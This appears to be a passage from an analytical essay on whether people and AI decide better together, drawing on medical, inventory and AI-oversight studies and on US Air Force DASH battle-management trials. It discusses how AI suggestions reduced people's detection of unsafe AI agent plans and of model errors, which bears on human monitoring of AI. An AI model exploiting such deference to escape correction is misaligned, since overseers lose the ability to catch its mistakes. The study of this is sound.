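In the new analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas in the 2024 analysis they made no measurable difference. Pairs also did better on both measures when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas to test, because researchers may divide the work mainly in tasks that suit such a division.

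Similarly, *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. It notes, however, that the doctors and AI together did not automatically do better than the AI alone.

### How help can cost people their corrections

A person can improve on a machine's answer only when the machine is wrong and the person is right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how often this happens on 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI, from checking facts to recognising unsafe plans. They recruited 416 people online and took the most common answer among three of them as the human answer to each question.

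Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, was right 65.3% of the time and people were right 62.5% of the time. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and Sonnet was right and people wrong on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which answer to accept would have scored 78%.

The researchers also tested people who had help. In one version, people saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, with a reason for each. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but their answers became more like Sonnet's. They did better on the questions that Sonnet got right by itself, but on those it got wrong, they scored only 20.6%, compared with 36.7% without help. Because people were correcting fewer of Sonnet's errors, even someone who always knew whether to accept the person's answer or Sonnet's would now score only about 72%.

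On one set of unsafe plans for AI agents, people judged 89.7% correctly without help and 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions. The raters were not officers. The researchers had picked questions that models find hard, and they do not claim that the help caused the difference. But if the same happened at a headquarters, officers with an AI adviser would approve more bad strikes, and this might not show in their overall accuracy.

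An army could ask reviewers to record their own answer before they see the machine's. This takes longer, and someone still has to settle disagreements. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data and methods for choosing between human and AI answers, mostly by comparing their confidence. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. But the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini overlapped more with each other than with people's, so a person may provide a better second opinion than another model.

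Some pairs do decide better together than apart. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which 69 participants ordered stock without knowing future demand or exactly when deliveries would arrive. People who saw a standard formula's recommendation scored 0.466 on a scale of profit. A language model that used the formula scored 0.482 by itself, and people who saw the model's recommendation and reasoning scored 0.534. People helped most when the model misread the situation, for example by failing to notice that an order had gone missing.

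When the model placed the orders and people could only give it general guidance every four rounds, they scored 0.464, no better than the model alone. That is a warning for officers who expect to control a machine through occasional instructions, though it comes from one classroom game. The players also saw each round what had arrived and what had sold. An army supply officer gets similar feedback, but an officer who approves strikes may never learn which targets were wrong.

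### What the Air Force's trials compared

The US Air Force has been testing AI for battle staffs in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week trial in Las Vegas, software teams build tools for part of battle management, and military crews try them on simulated problems.

The best-known figures come from DASH 3, held in September 2025. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, describes six company teams and one military team working with American, Canadian and British operators. The task was to produce courses of action (sequences of steps to carry out the commander's intent) for problems such as moving aircraft to another base. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, which the Air Force describes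 as up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid.

These figures compare machines with people. Henley gives no score for people working with the tools, so the figures cannot show augmentation or synergy. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. That suggests people could improve them, but nobody has published how good the improved plans were.

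The conditions also favoured the machines, as Colonel John Ohlund, the programme's director, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave crews unfamiliar problems and one hour to solve them. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and people under pressure forgot or misremembered parts of them. The company with the best tool had reformatted all the data beforehand so that its software could read them.

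The 97% is also the best tool's score, while the 48% is the typical human result. If all seven teams' tools produced valid plans 85% of the time, and evaluators scored 20 plans from each, the luckiest tool would score about 95% on average. Such luck could inflate the 97%, but it could not explain most of the 49-point gap. How evaluators judged the plans might matter more. In its account, the Air Force does not explain the evaluators' criteria or whether they knew which plans came from machines.

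Crews worked under time pressure, but neither account mentions exhausted crews, false reports or lost links as test conditions. The data were unclassified stand-ins for real data, and organisers manually announced weather problems, such as a closed airfield. At the bridge, the staff would have had a few doubtful reports instead of 20 tidy pages. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

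DASH 2, two months earlier, did compare people alone with people using the software, on choosing a weapon for an identified target. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people alone. It was about as accurate as people. Henley does not give the accuracy of people and software together, which would show whether they made a better team.

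Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem. A crew with three minutes per problem would have 0.6 seconds to consider each option, so it has to rely on the software's ranking. That ranking could be wrong, since DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. Only about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, although a single fix would have raised this above 90%.

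In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools for three steps in one trial. A captain said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier, according to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. A week's practice may explain some of the improvement. In July, crews worked both with and without the tools while the rules of engagement changed, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no accuracy figures. Ohlund says future trials will present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer.

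To find out whether people and the tools decide better together than apart, the Air Force would have to score people alone, the tools alone and both together on the same problems. It could then repeat the test with a few false reports in the briefing, a broken communications link, and crews at the end of a night shift.

### What a veto must achieve as machines improve

Machines that are usually right still make some bad mistakes. In a test of 150 medical cases, graders rated 4.7% of the AI model Opus's answers poor or very poor, compared with 20.7% of physicians' answers, according to *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026). A person who supervises such a machine has to catch its few errors without overriding many of its correct answers.

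Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 truck-or-armour labels and changes those he thinks are wrong. Because there are only two labels, each change either corrects an error or creates one. If he catches 60% of the machine's errors, he can afford this many needless changes before the pair does worse than the machine alone:

| Machine's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 labels | Errors he corrects | Correct labels he can afford to change |
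|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 150 | 90 | 90 of 850 (10.6%) |
| 95% | 50 | 30 | 30 of 950 (3.2%) |
| 99% | 10 | 6 | 6 of 990 (0.6%) |

A reviewer whose skill stays the same helps less as the machine improves, and eventually lowers its accuracy. If he wrongly changes 3% of correct labels, he would raise the accuracy of the 85% machine to about 91%, hardly affect the 95% machine, and lower the 99% machine to under 97%.

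The reviewer can avoid this by overruling the machine only when he has information it lacks. Suppose the machine is right 95% of the time, the reviewer is right 70% of the time from the same video, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the machine is right 89% of the time. But if a telephone call to the convoy raises the reviewer's accuracy to 99%, he is right in 84% of their disagreements. In battle, nobody knows either accuracy exactly. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) analyses how uncertainty can make it harder to gain from combining human and AI judgements.

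The case for a human veto is stronger when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose 950 of 1,000 proposed strikes are right, and hitting the wrong vehicle is four times as bad as sparing an enemy one. A reviewer who stops 30 of the 50 wrong strikes can also stop up to 120 of the right ones, or 12.6%, before he does more harm than good. An army could get some of the same protection without a reviewer by making the software hold fire whenever its confidence score is low, but that would not prevent errors with high confidence scores, such as mistaking a decoy for a tank.

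People and machines can also divide the work and answer different questions. On the bridge road, software could compare the reports and label the vehicles while the analyst tried to reach the convoy. She would add information that the software lacks, and she would have less reason to copy its answer. *AutoAnalysis* reports better results for divided work, which is a reason to test such arrangements.

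### Aims and responsibility

Accuracy can be scored only after somebody has decided what counts as a right answer. In DASH 3, the briefing documents stated the commander's intent for both the crews and the software. Suppose one plan would save the bridge at serious risk to a bomber crew, while another would protect the crew but leave the infantry exposed for two more hours. Both could be valid, and a validity score would not show which was better. A commander has to decide whose lives to risk and whether the bridge is worth it, since software might predict that choice but would lack the authority to make it.

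The Air Force's trials keep some of this distinction. Ohlund said an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation, but prepares the options for a general who does. According to Henley, Ohlund wants computers to prepare those options. They could do all of that work without gaining the general's authority, provided the general still has time to question the options and ask for others.

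Somebody also has to answer for the result, but having an officer approve every strike may be a poor way to make him responsible. If an army correctly tells its officers that overruling the machine usually makes things worse, an officer who follows that advice and approves a wrong strike has had little real choice. It would be unfair to blame him and excuse the people who chose the machine, tested it and decided how many errors to accept.
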